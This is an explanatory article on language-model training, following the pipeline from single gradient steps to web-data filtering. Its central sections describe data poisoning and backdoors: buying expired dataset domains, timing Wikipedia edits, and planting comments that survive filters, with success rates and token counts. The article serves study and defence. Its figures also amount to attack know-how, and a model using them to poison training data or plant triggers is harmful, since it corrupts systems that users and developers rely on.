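# How language models learn from raw text and fine-tuning, and why that makes them exploitable

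## What a language model is and what one training step does

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and other well-known chat assistants run on such models. Developers train them in two main phases. In the first, the network learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of it, most of it from the web. In the second, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, after which it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The model's abilities come mostly from the first phase, while the second mostly shapes how it responds and the particular job it does. Both phases adjust the network to fit the data it is given, so anyone who can change the data can change the model. How much the model changes, and whether anyone would notice,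 depends on how training works, starting with a single training step.

### Tokens, scores and parameters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits the text into tokens before it reaches the network, and the developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, in advance. Given a piece of text, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that".

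Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary

For the four words this gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To produce text, the software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Before drawing, it usually shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, so that very unlikely ones seldom turn up. The software answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, so should "Darwin".

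The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that determine the scores. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ren, 2025), repeats an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has about a trillion. Training adjusts the parameters automatically, over and over, in whichever direction makes the training text more probable.

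### The loss

The procedure needs a measure of error, and for language models that measure is very simple. At each position in a text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

If the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, 0.01 gives about 4.61, and 1 gives zero.

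No human has to label the text, because the next token in the document is the correct answer, and this makes training on trillions of tokens affordable. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". After computing the loss at one position, the training program replaces the model's guess with the real token and moves to the next position, so each token serves first as the correct answer and then as context for later predictions. Whoever writes a document therefore supplies both the context and the correct answers that the model is trained on.

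### One step by hand

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a help assistant on its website. The assistant should answer questions about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and deliveries, and pass medical questions to a pharmacist. The chain will start from a model that another company trained on web text, some of which mentions the chain.

During training, the model processes the words "On Sundays the pharmacy is". In a simplified example with a vocabulary of only three tokens, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "closed", 0.2 to "busy" and 0.1 to "open". The next word in the training text is "open", so the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

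The gradient is a list of slopes: for each score, how fast the loss would rise if that score rose a little. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

loss = −(score of the actual token) + ln(sum of e^score over the vocabulary)

and the slope of this with respect to any one score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the one that actually came next. So the gradient is simply the prediction minus the right answer: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) minus (0, 0, 1), which is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9).

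Gradient descent moves each score against its slope. With a step size of 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, the score of "closed" falls by 0.7, that of "busy" falls by 0.2 and that of "open" rises by 0.9. Lowering a score by x is the same as multiplying the token's probability by e^(-x) and then rescaling the three probabilities to add up to 1.

| Next token | Probability before | Gradient on the score | Before rescaling | Probability after |
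|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.348 | 0.46 |
| busy | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.22 |
| open | 0.10 | −0.9 | 0.246 | 0.32 |

The loss on this word has fallen from 2.30 to about 1.12. "Busy" has become slightly more likely even though its score fell, because the score of "closed" fell further.

Suppose the model had already given "open" a probability of 0.9, with 0.06 for "closed" and 0.04 for "busy". The gradient on "open" would be −0.1, a ninth of what it was. The same step would raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.91 and cut the loss by about 0.014, compared with 1.18 when "open" started at 0.10. Ren treats this gap between prediction and answer as a force, with a strength and a direction. The model changes much more on text it predicts poorly than on text it already predicts well. Repeating the same sentence also works, but each step cuts the loss by less. In the three-token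 example, the probability of "open" goes from 0.10 to 0.32, then to 0.58, then to 0.72.

### From one step to billions of parameters

Real training cannot adjust the scores directly, because they are only the network's output, so it adjusts the parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each parameter contributed to each score. Each update averages the gradient over many tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 8 million tokens and multiplied the gradient by a step size that peaked at 0.0006. At that batch size, 5.5 trillion tokens come to somewhat under 700,000 updates, and one sentence about Sunday opening is a tiny part of one update. Developers also carry over momentum from earlier updates and cap very large gradients, so the size of a real update tracks surprise less closely than in the hand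 calculation.

Sharing parameters also means that a step on one example shifts the predictions on others, which matters more for manipulation. Ren breaks this effect into three factors: the prediction gap on the training example, the similarity of the two examples as measured by the network's gradients, and a correction for what the model already predicts on the second example. In a demonstration on images of handwritten digits, one deliberately large step on a "4" also raised the probability of the answer "4" for a similar-looking "9", but left the predictions for a "0" almost unchanged. The formula is an approximation for a single small step, and digits are very different from web pages. By the same reasoning, though, a page about one branch's Sunday hours should shift predictions about other branches more than predictions about the weather.

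*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes how these pushes add up in the simplest case, a model that produces a single token and trains on data in which different answers occur with different frequencies. The gradient on the scores is then the model's probabilities minus those frequencies, so it reaches zero when the two match. If seven in ten pages say that the pharmacy is closed on Sundays and three in ten say that it is open, the loss is lowest when the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of which is right. Someone who wants the model to answer "open" can therefore publish more pages that say so, without refuting the others. This is easier for questions that hardly anyone else has written about. Real models only approximate these frequencies, and developers remove duplicate pages before training, which makes publishing copies of the same page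 less effective.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, not on who wrote the text, why they wrote it or whether it is true. If the model finds a correct notice, an out-of-date one, a joke and a deliberate lie equally probable, they affect its scores equally. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what prediction can teach include "The square root of 4 is 2" and "The professor said that he". The first teaches some arithmetic. Enough sentences like the second can teach a model to associate professors only with men, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two lessons.

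Text often contains clues about its source, and a model can learn to use them. Patient leaflets and forum posts continue differently, so telling them apart improves prediction and lowers the loss. But recognising a leaflet's style doesn't check its claims, and anyone who can imitate that style can reproduce the clues. The people who choose and filter the data have to make any judgement about truth or motive, because the loss measures only prediction.

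### The stages, and where an attacker can reach them

Few developers publish how much data they use at each stage, but the developers of Olmo 3 released their data and code along with the finished models. The fine-tuning figures below are for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | What happens | Amount in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Developers gather web pages and other documents and filter them | 252.6 billion crawled web documents; 9.31 trillion tokens after cleaning, with other sources added |
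| Pretraining | The network learns to predict the next token; the result is a base model | A mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (the larger model stopped at 5.5 trillion), then two smaller mixes of 50 to 100 billion each |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples turns the base model into an assistant | About 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and about 105,000 tasks with automatic scoring |
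| Use | The model answers requests; its parameters stay fixed | No training data; up to about 65,000 tokens of text at a time |

Pretraining, counting the two smaller mixes, also took most of the time, about 47 of the roughly 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent on the first 32-billion-parameter Think model. Yet fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining. If the pharmacy mistakenly writes "open on Sundays" into its example answers, the arithmetic is the same as in the table for "closed", "busy" and "open".

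Using a model, unlike training it, leaves its weights unchanged. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network. A misleading document that the pharmacy's assistant reads on Tuesday can make that day's answer wrong, but it won't affect Wednesday's unless someone gives it to the model again. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates training-time attacks, which include poisoning, from attacks during use, which include manipulation through instructions.

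Data poisoning means putting material into training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In the pharmacy's case, a backdoored assistant might answer every ordinary question correctly but recommend one company's products whenever a customer's message contained a certain phrase. An employee who tested it with questions about Sunday opening and late deliveries would find nothing wrong.

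## Collecting and cleaning the raw text

The pharmacy chain will never see most of the text behind its assistant. The company that trained the base model chose that text and, before training began, discarded most of what it had gathered. Two open corpora show how this is done. Ettinger and colleagues assembled Dolma 3 for Olmo 3, and the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of English web text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) chose FineWeb's cleaning steps by training more than 70 small models and comparing ones that differed only in their data. They compared the models' scores on standard tests, such as school science questions, so a step that let through a few planted pages would have looked no worse than one that kept them out.

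### From web page to plain text

Both teams started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. Using it saves a developer the expense of running a crawler. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own. The archive lacks sites that block crawlers, and it holds each page as it was on the day the crawler visited, including any mistakes and vandalism.

A saved web page is mostly code, menus and notices, so a program called an extractor is used to pull out the text. Common Crawl offers a ready-made plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too many leftover menus in it. They ran their own extractor on the raw pages, which took more computing time but produced better models. An extractor's selection is only a guess, so it can drop useful text. If a pharmacy prints its Sunday hours at the foot of every page, the extractor may remove them along with the menu. Extraction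 also strips out the markup that separated an article from the readers' comments underneath, so both become one run of text.

A language filter and some simple rules come next. FineWeb used a small program to estimate the probability that each page was in English, and dropped pages below 0.65. About 40% of documents passed, and the other 60% became the raw material for *FineWeb2* (2025), a later corpus for other languages. The rules remove pages that come from blocklisted sites, are very short or very long, or are full of symbols or repetition. In Dolma 3, the rules and the English filter together removed about 85% of the crawled documents and left 38.8 billion.

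Crude filtering rules can delete a lot of text. C4, an older corpus, leaves out every line that doesn't end in punctuation. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules, this one produced the biggest gain on a test of sentence completion, but it deleted around 30% of the tokens. They replaced it with a rule that discards a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10%. Either rule would remove a page containing only a table of opening hours, because the lines of the table don't end in punctuation.

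### Removing copies

The web contains many copies of the same text. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents. They then deleted pages that were nearly the same, and finally long passages that recurred across different pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. Models trained on text with fewer repeats need fewer tokens to reach the same performance, and they memorise less of the text word for word. But removing near-duplicates can also delete useful pages that resemble each other for good reason. If a chain has 200 branch pages that differ only in address and hours, the software may keep just one.

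Removing more copies does not always improve a model. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots at once, their models barely improved. The process had deleted as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in one from 2013 the remaining tenth was worse than the deleted text, with more advertising and more lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so they are removed as copies, while spam that nobody copied is kept as unique. The team decided to remove near-copies within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

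*K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, instead treats the number of copies as a rough sign of quality. A document with two to five duplicates gets a weight of 3 in the training mix, and one with more than 1,000 gets a weight of 10. Someone might gain influence under this scheme by posting the same text on many sites.

### Scoring quality and mixing sources

Nobody can read billions of pages, so software has to estimate quality too. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were answers to instructions, explanations from a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots. The bad examples were a 30-gigabyte sample of ordinary web text. The classifier therefore scores a page by how much it resembles a helpful answer.

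FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on those scores to rate the whole corpus. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher cut it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the subset scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the filter removed much of the material on business, law, entertainment and travel, and the models became worse at predicting Reddit posts and general web text.

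Neither classifier checks whether a text is true or why it was written. Both can score a fluent paragraph that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine above an accurate list of branch opening hours, because the paragraph reads more like a chatbot's answer or a textbook. Developers can also use classifiers to remove whole subjects and so limit a model's abilities, but that kind of filtering isn't designed to catch planted text.

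After scoring the pages, developers decide how much of each kind to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures. They fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its mixture, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. It contains far more science and software than the web does. In a trial, larger models trained on it did better on average than models trained on the web's natural proportions, though slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The final mix is 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% code.

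Within each topic, higher-scoring pages appear more often in the training data. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. This makes more use of a limited supply of good text, but a planted page that scored in the top 5% would also appear seven times.

Some developers also have another model rewrite the text. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in a later, smaller Olmo 3 mix are labeled "synthetic", including flashcards made from Reddit posts and reading questions made from Wikipedia articles. Rewriting produces cleaner text and more text in useful formats, but it also introduces the rewriting model's mistakes and may make false claims better written without correcting them.

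### Expired domains and editable pages

Until a few years ago, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it.

One attack targeted image datasets. The maintainers of LAION-400M and similar datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains on the list have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from them. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. They bought a few such domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests, which revealed more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In an experiment on their own copy, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset,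 made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two datasets and found no signs that anyone had already tried this. FineWeb is less exposed to this attack because its makers distribute the text itself.

The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before it was copied. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a false edit that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the public edit history alone that a well-timed attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep any real attack well below these figures.

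Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training text than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the tokens in the Dolma 3 mix. Most of the text now comes from ordinary websites, many of which let strangers add text.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would reach a training corpus. They multiplied three shares:

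P(reaches the corpus) = P(page is open to comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran Dolma 3's extractor, which kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5%. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15%.

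The filters removed most of the pages, but the planted comments had little effect on this. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. One comment that made a plainly false claim about physics easily passed the quality threshold. Using a model to revise the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve the results, perhaps because a page's score depends mostly on the rest of its content.

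The first share is the least reliable of the three because it counts all pages where comments appear, and a stranger can't necessarily post on all of them. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. For an attacker without accounts, the overall figure would therefore be about 0.03% instead of 0.13%. Spam protection on a site's server, which can't be detected from a saved page, would lower it further. The team tested posting only on private installations of WordPress, the most common blogging software, and not on real websites. The filter figure comes from a single open pipeline, and a company with other filters might let through far more or far less.

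Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills later. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements sat in sealed frames that the crawler could not read, and advertisers had written none of the text outside those frames.

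Rewriting, the last cleaning step, worked only against the crudest material. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, paraphrase pages containing several kinds of planted text. Garbled characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and the triggers attached to harmful answers in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because the attack was in their meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps.

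### From planted claims to a model's preferences

Graf and colleagues tested whether such claims change a model. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on Dolma 3 web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two answers that were identical except for which company they favoured. An unbiased model would give the higher probability to the answer matching the planted passages about half the time. Afterwards they fine-tuned every model on clean example answers and repeated the test.

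The table gives the shift towards the planted side, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without planted text.

| Parameters | 0.1% of tokens planted: base model | Same, after clean fine-tuning | 0.001% of tokens planted: base model | Same, after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
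| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At the higher rate, the largest base model preferred the planted side 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for its clean counterpart. Fine-tuning cut that 19-point gap to 2.6 points, which may be noise, since the test used only 20 new comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. When the passages had no question-and-answer labels, fine-tuning changed the shift at that size from +18.2 points to −0.3. Clean fine-tuning seems to give real protection, though it may have hidden the preference from this test without erasing it. At the lower rate, larger base models shifted more, but all the models tested were much smaller than the Olmo 3 models, so the shift could grow or shrink at larger sizes.

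The training rates are shares of tokens, while the 0.13% is a share of pages. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. In a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, a rate of 0.001% would take about 1.2 million surviving comments, and 0.1% would take about 120 million. Only about 4% of planted comments survive extraction and filtering, so an attacker would have to post about 30 million to reach the lower rate and 3 billion to reach the higher one. A backdoor might need far fewer. In experiments by Souly and colleagues (2025), 250 documents were enough, and at 0.13% an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many in.

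### Remedies and what they cost

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but tested none. The most direct is to delete comments or filter them separately. Deleting them all would lose real answers and corrections, and the Dolma 3 classifier uses forum explanations as examples of good writing. A separate filter would keep more, but it has to run while the page's markup still shows where the comments begin.

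It would help if developers stored each passage's web address, the date of the crawl and whether the site's owner or a visitor wrote it. They could then give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and trace a bad passage after someone discovers it. But WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so many harmless blogs would also get less weight. And deleting a passage from the corpus doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the developer may have to train the model again.

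Comparing successive crawls of the same page would show where visitors had recently added text. But most additions would be harmless, and someone would have to store the old versions and sort through the differences. The comparison would also have to happen before duplicates are removed. Ettinger and colleagues kept only the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages, so a page with a new comment could replace the earlier version that lacked it.

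For datasets that list the addresses of files, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and any change to the file changes the hash, so the downloading program can reject files that don't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea. But harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also break the match. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A hash also doesn't help if the file was already bad when the maintainers listed it.

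To keep malicious edits out of copies of Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors make corrections. They estimate that editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Changes too subtle for editors to notice would still get through.

The pharmacy chain can't apply any of this to text that another company has already collected. It can ask that company what records it keeps, and it can stop strangers from posting on its own pages.

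### Spoiling data in protest

Some people now openly try to spoil training data. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began supplying website owners with faulty code for AI crawlers to collect, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Its organisers want to damage machine intelligence, which they call a threat to the human species. According to an unnamed source, they work for major American AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many sites will join or how easily developers will filter out the faulty code.

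A Reddit forum with similar aims also started that January. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) puts its size in August at 34,000 users, while AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) puts it at 46,000 followers. Both describe the same success, a DuckDuckGo search summary that falsely reported Donald Trump's death from rabies. But as Exame explains, the search tool had retrieved and summarised the forum's invented posts, so the false answer is not evidence that the forum has changed any model's parameters.

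TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because their developers clean the data, and that specialised systems in hospitals and banks could be harmed more because they have narrower data and fewer checks. None of these reports measures an effect on a trained model. Faulty code from Poison Fountain would have to pass the same filters as other text, and outsiders can seldom check whether it did, because most companies do not publish their training data.

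## What pretraining takes from the text

During pretraining, the model learns common patterns first because they appear in every batch, while rare ones hardly ever appear. It learns word frequencies, then short sequences of words, and later grammar, facts and procedures that work on new cases, though these stages overlap a lot. The model's early reliance on word frequencies and short sequences never quite disappears, and it explains many of the mistakes that finished models make.

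### The order of learning

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) follows the early part of this sequence in 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three network designs. The researchers measured the probability each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. They tried to predict those probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

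At first the models mostly learned which words are common. When the influence of word frequency peaked, the three quantities together accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. After that, word frequency became less influential and five-word sequences became more so. Very early in training, a model would continue "On Sundays the pharmacy is" with a common word such as "the", whatever came before. Somewhat later it would favour words that often follow "pharmacy is", and "Sundays" would make much difference only after that.

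Counting short sequences doesn't produce reliable grammar. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and its counterpart with "He" and "his". A model that uses only the two previous words has to choose between "her" and "his" based on "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time. Using more words helps, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and most never occur in the training text. The model has to learn something more general, such as that the pronoun matches the subject. In the study by Michaelov and colleagues, the largest models moved furthest from simple word statistics late in training, when they had also begun to beat smaller models on standard tests. Even then, the three quantities explained at least half of the variation.

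Models take much longer to learn to compare two facts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The models first tended to pick the country that their training text had mentioned more often, then the country in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger country. The 32-billion-parameter model began to get the comparison right after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned it in the main stage of pretraining.

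### How a model continues a pattern

In pretraining, language models learn some procedures that carry over to new cases, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the parts of the network that do this, called induction heads, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and later has "Dr" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

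An attention head is a component that, at each token, selects some of the earlier tokens and copies information from them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the procedure into five steps. If "Dr" and "Okafor" are single tokens, it goes like this:

1. At "Okafor", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it, "Dr".
2. The early head copies information about "Dr" into the network's working data for "Okafor". That position now holds the name and a record of the word before it.
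3. At the second "Dr", a head in a later layer takes the current token and compares it with the records that the early head left at each position.
4. The best match is at "Okafor", because its record contains "Dr".
5. The later head copies "Okafor" to the output, which raises that token's score.

The procedure needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Okafor" and the second "Dr" share no information until the first layer has done its copying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes experiments in which researchers disabled these heads in small models built only from attention layers, and the models became worse at using patterns in their input. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. Larger models have more complicated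 versions of the mechanism, but the principle is the same.

An induction head copies false text as readily as true text. Suppose a customer wrongly writes that next-day delivery costs £1, and the assistant's reply has reached "next-day delivery costs". The head then makes "£1" a more likely continuation. Other parts of the network may outweigh it, especially if they hold the correct price.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

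A model can also reach a right answer without any single procedure for the task. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for these heuristics in Meta's Llama 3 8B and found individual neurons that responded to simple properties of the result. One was active when the result was even. Other heuristics of this kind apply to results in a range, such as 200 to 290, or to results with a particular remainder, such as 4 when divided by 5.

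Such rules could combine to answer 148 + 86, which is 234. The range rule raises the scores of all numbers from 200 to 290. The remainder rule raises the scores of numbers ending in 4 or 9, and the even-number rule eliminates those ending in 9. That leaves 204, 214, 224 and so on up to 284, and a neuron for results in the 230s would single out 234. None of these neurons adds the two numbers, but the correct answer gets the highest score because it fits every rule. If the last neuron failed to respond, the model might answer 224, which has the right final digit and looks plausible.

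### Frequency, wording and truth

The comparison experiments also show how much a model can rely on the frequency of names instead of facts. OLMo-2's training text mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Countries mentioned more often tend to be larger, so early in training a model can reduce its loss by picking the more familiar name, without learning any areas. Chan and colleagues also asked which of two things was smaller, a question for which the more familiar name is usually wrong. They used nine kinds of comparison, including the areas of countries and the birth years of well-known people. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers in eight of the nine "smaller" versions.

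To test whether frequency was the cause, Chan and colleagues trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on text selected so that every country appeared about equally often. This made the early preference for familiar names much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Late in training, the small models trained on ordinary text were still more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar country.

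What a model learns from a fact in its training text depends on how the fact is worded as well as how often it appears. Kalai and colleagues list the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", among the known causes of error. A model trained many times on "The Harbour Street branch is managed by Dr Okafor" may complete that sentence correctly but fail when asked which branch Dr Okafor manages. This fits Ren's account, in which a training step carries over only to examples that the network treats as similar.

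If dozens of directories repeat a pharmacy chain's hours from last year, the chain would do better to correct them than to rely on one notice on its own website. It should also state the hours in full sentences, not only in a table. Fine-tuning reduces some common misconceptions, but its examples are unlikely to include a wrong opening time at one branch.

### Passages stored word for word

Most training text leaves only a faint trace in the parameters, but a model can store some passages well enough to reproduce them. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the tokens just before a passage and checking whether it continues with the exact text. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and fed each piece of output back in. They reconstructed the whole book with very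 high similarity to the original.

Few texts are stored that thoroughly. Ma and colleagues could extract more from popular books than from obscure ones, probably because popular books appear in the training data many times. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and also found that memorisation varied widely. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few, but most models had memorised little of many other books.

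Larger models memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested how much of *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from Llama 2 models. By one measure, the share rose from about 1% for the smallest model to about 21% for the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. Hardly any of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* could be extracted from a Llama 2 model of any size. Counting only exact matches misses some copying. For one passage, the exact text had a probability of practically zero, but versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 0.86.

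If a letter containing a customer's prescription leaked and spread to many websites, a model trained on those sites might be able to recite it. Fine-tuning can teach the model not to recite such text, but the model may still have it memorized. Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 reduced recitation, and Ma and colleagues confirmed that further fine-tuning could undo this by changing a tiny fraction of the weights. So a developer that wants to keep private letters out of a model's answers has to remove them before pretraining.

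### Shortcuts

Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer instead of the rule that determines it. Familiar names are one such cue. Relying on a country's position is stranger, because position carried no information about the answer in the tests by Chan and colleagues. They asked about every pair in both orders, so always choosing the first country, or always the last, would be right exactly half the time.

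The amount of relevant training data determined whether the small models stopped relying on this shortcut. Chan and colleagues kept the total at 1.1 billion tokens and replaced a varying share of ordinary text with sentences stating correct comparisons.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the small models learned about country areas |
|---|---|
| None | Familiar names first, then position; never the correct comparison |
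| 0.01% | The same |
| 0.1% | Familiar names, then position for a while; correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Familiar names, then the correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

The added sentences used the same wording as the test questions, which makes the task easier than learning from ordinary text. Even so, at the two lowest shares the models developed a strong preference for one position and kept it for the rest of training. OLMo-2 was trained without added sentences, and its two smaller versions also ended up choosing by position.

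Someone who asks a question only once may never notice that the model is relying on a cue in the wording rather than the facts. If the pharmacy's assistant correctly says that Harbour Street closes later than Mill Lane, it may have picked the first branch in the question. An employee can check by asking again with the branches in the other order. They can test other suspected cues, such as a brand name or the length of an answer, by changing the cue, keeping the facts the same and seeing whether the answer changes.

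### The implied author

Clues about who wrote a text help a model predict the rest of it, and a small example shows how much. Suppose that 10% of the documents about medicines are official leaflets and 90% are forum posts. "Do not exceed the stated dose" appears in 20% of the leaflets and 0.2% of the posts. Once the phrase has appeared, the probability that the document is a leaflet is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.002) ≈ 0.92

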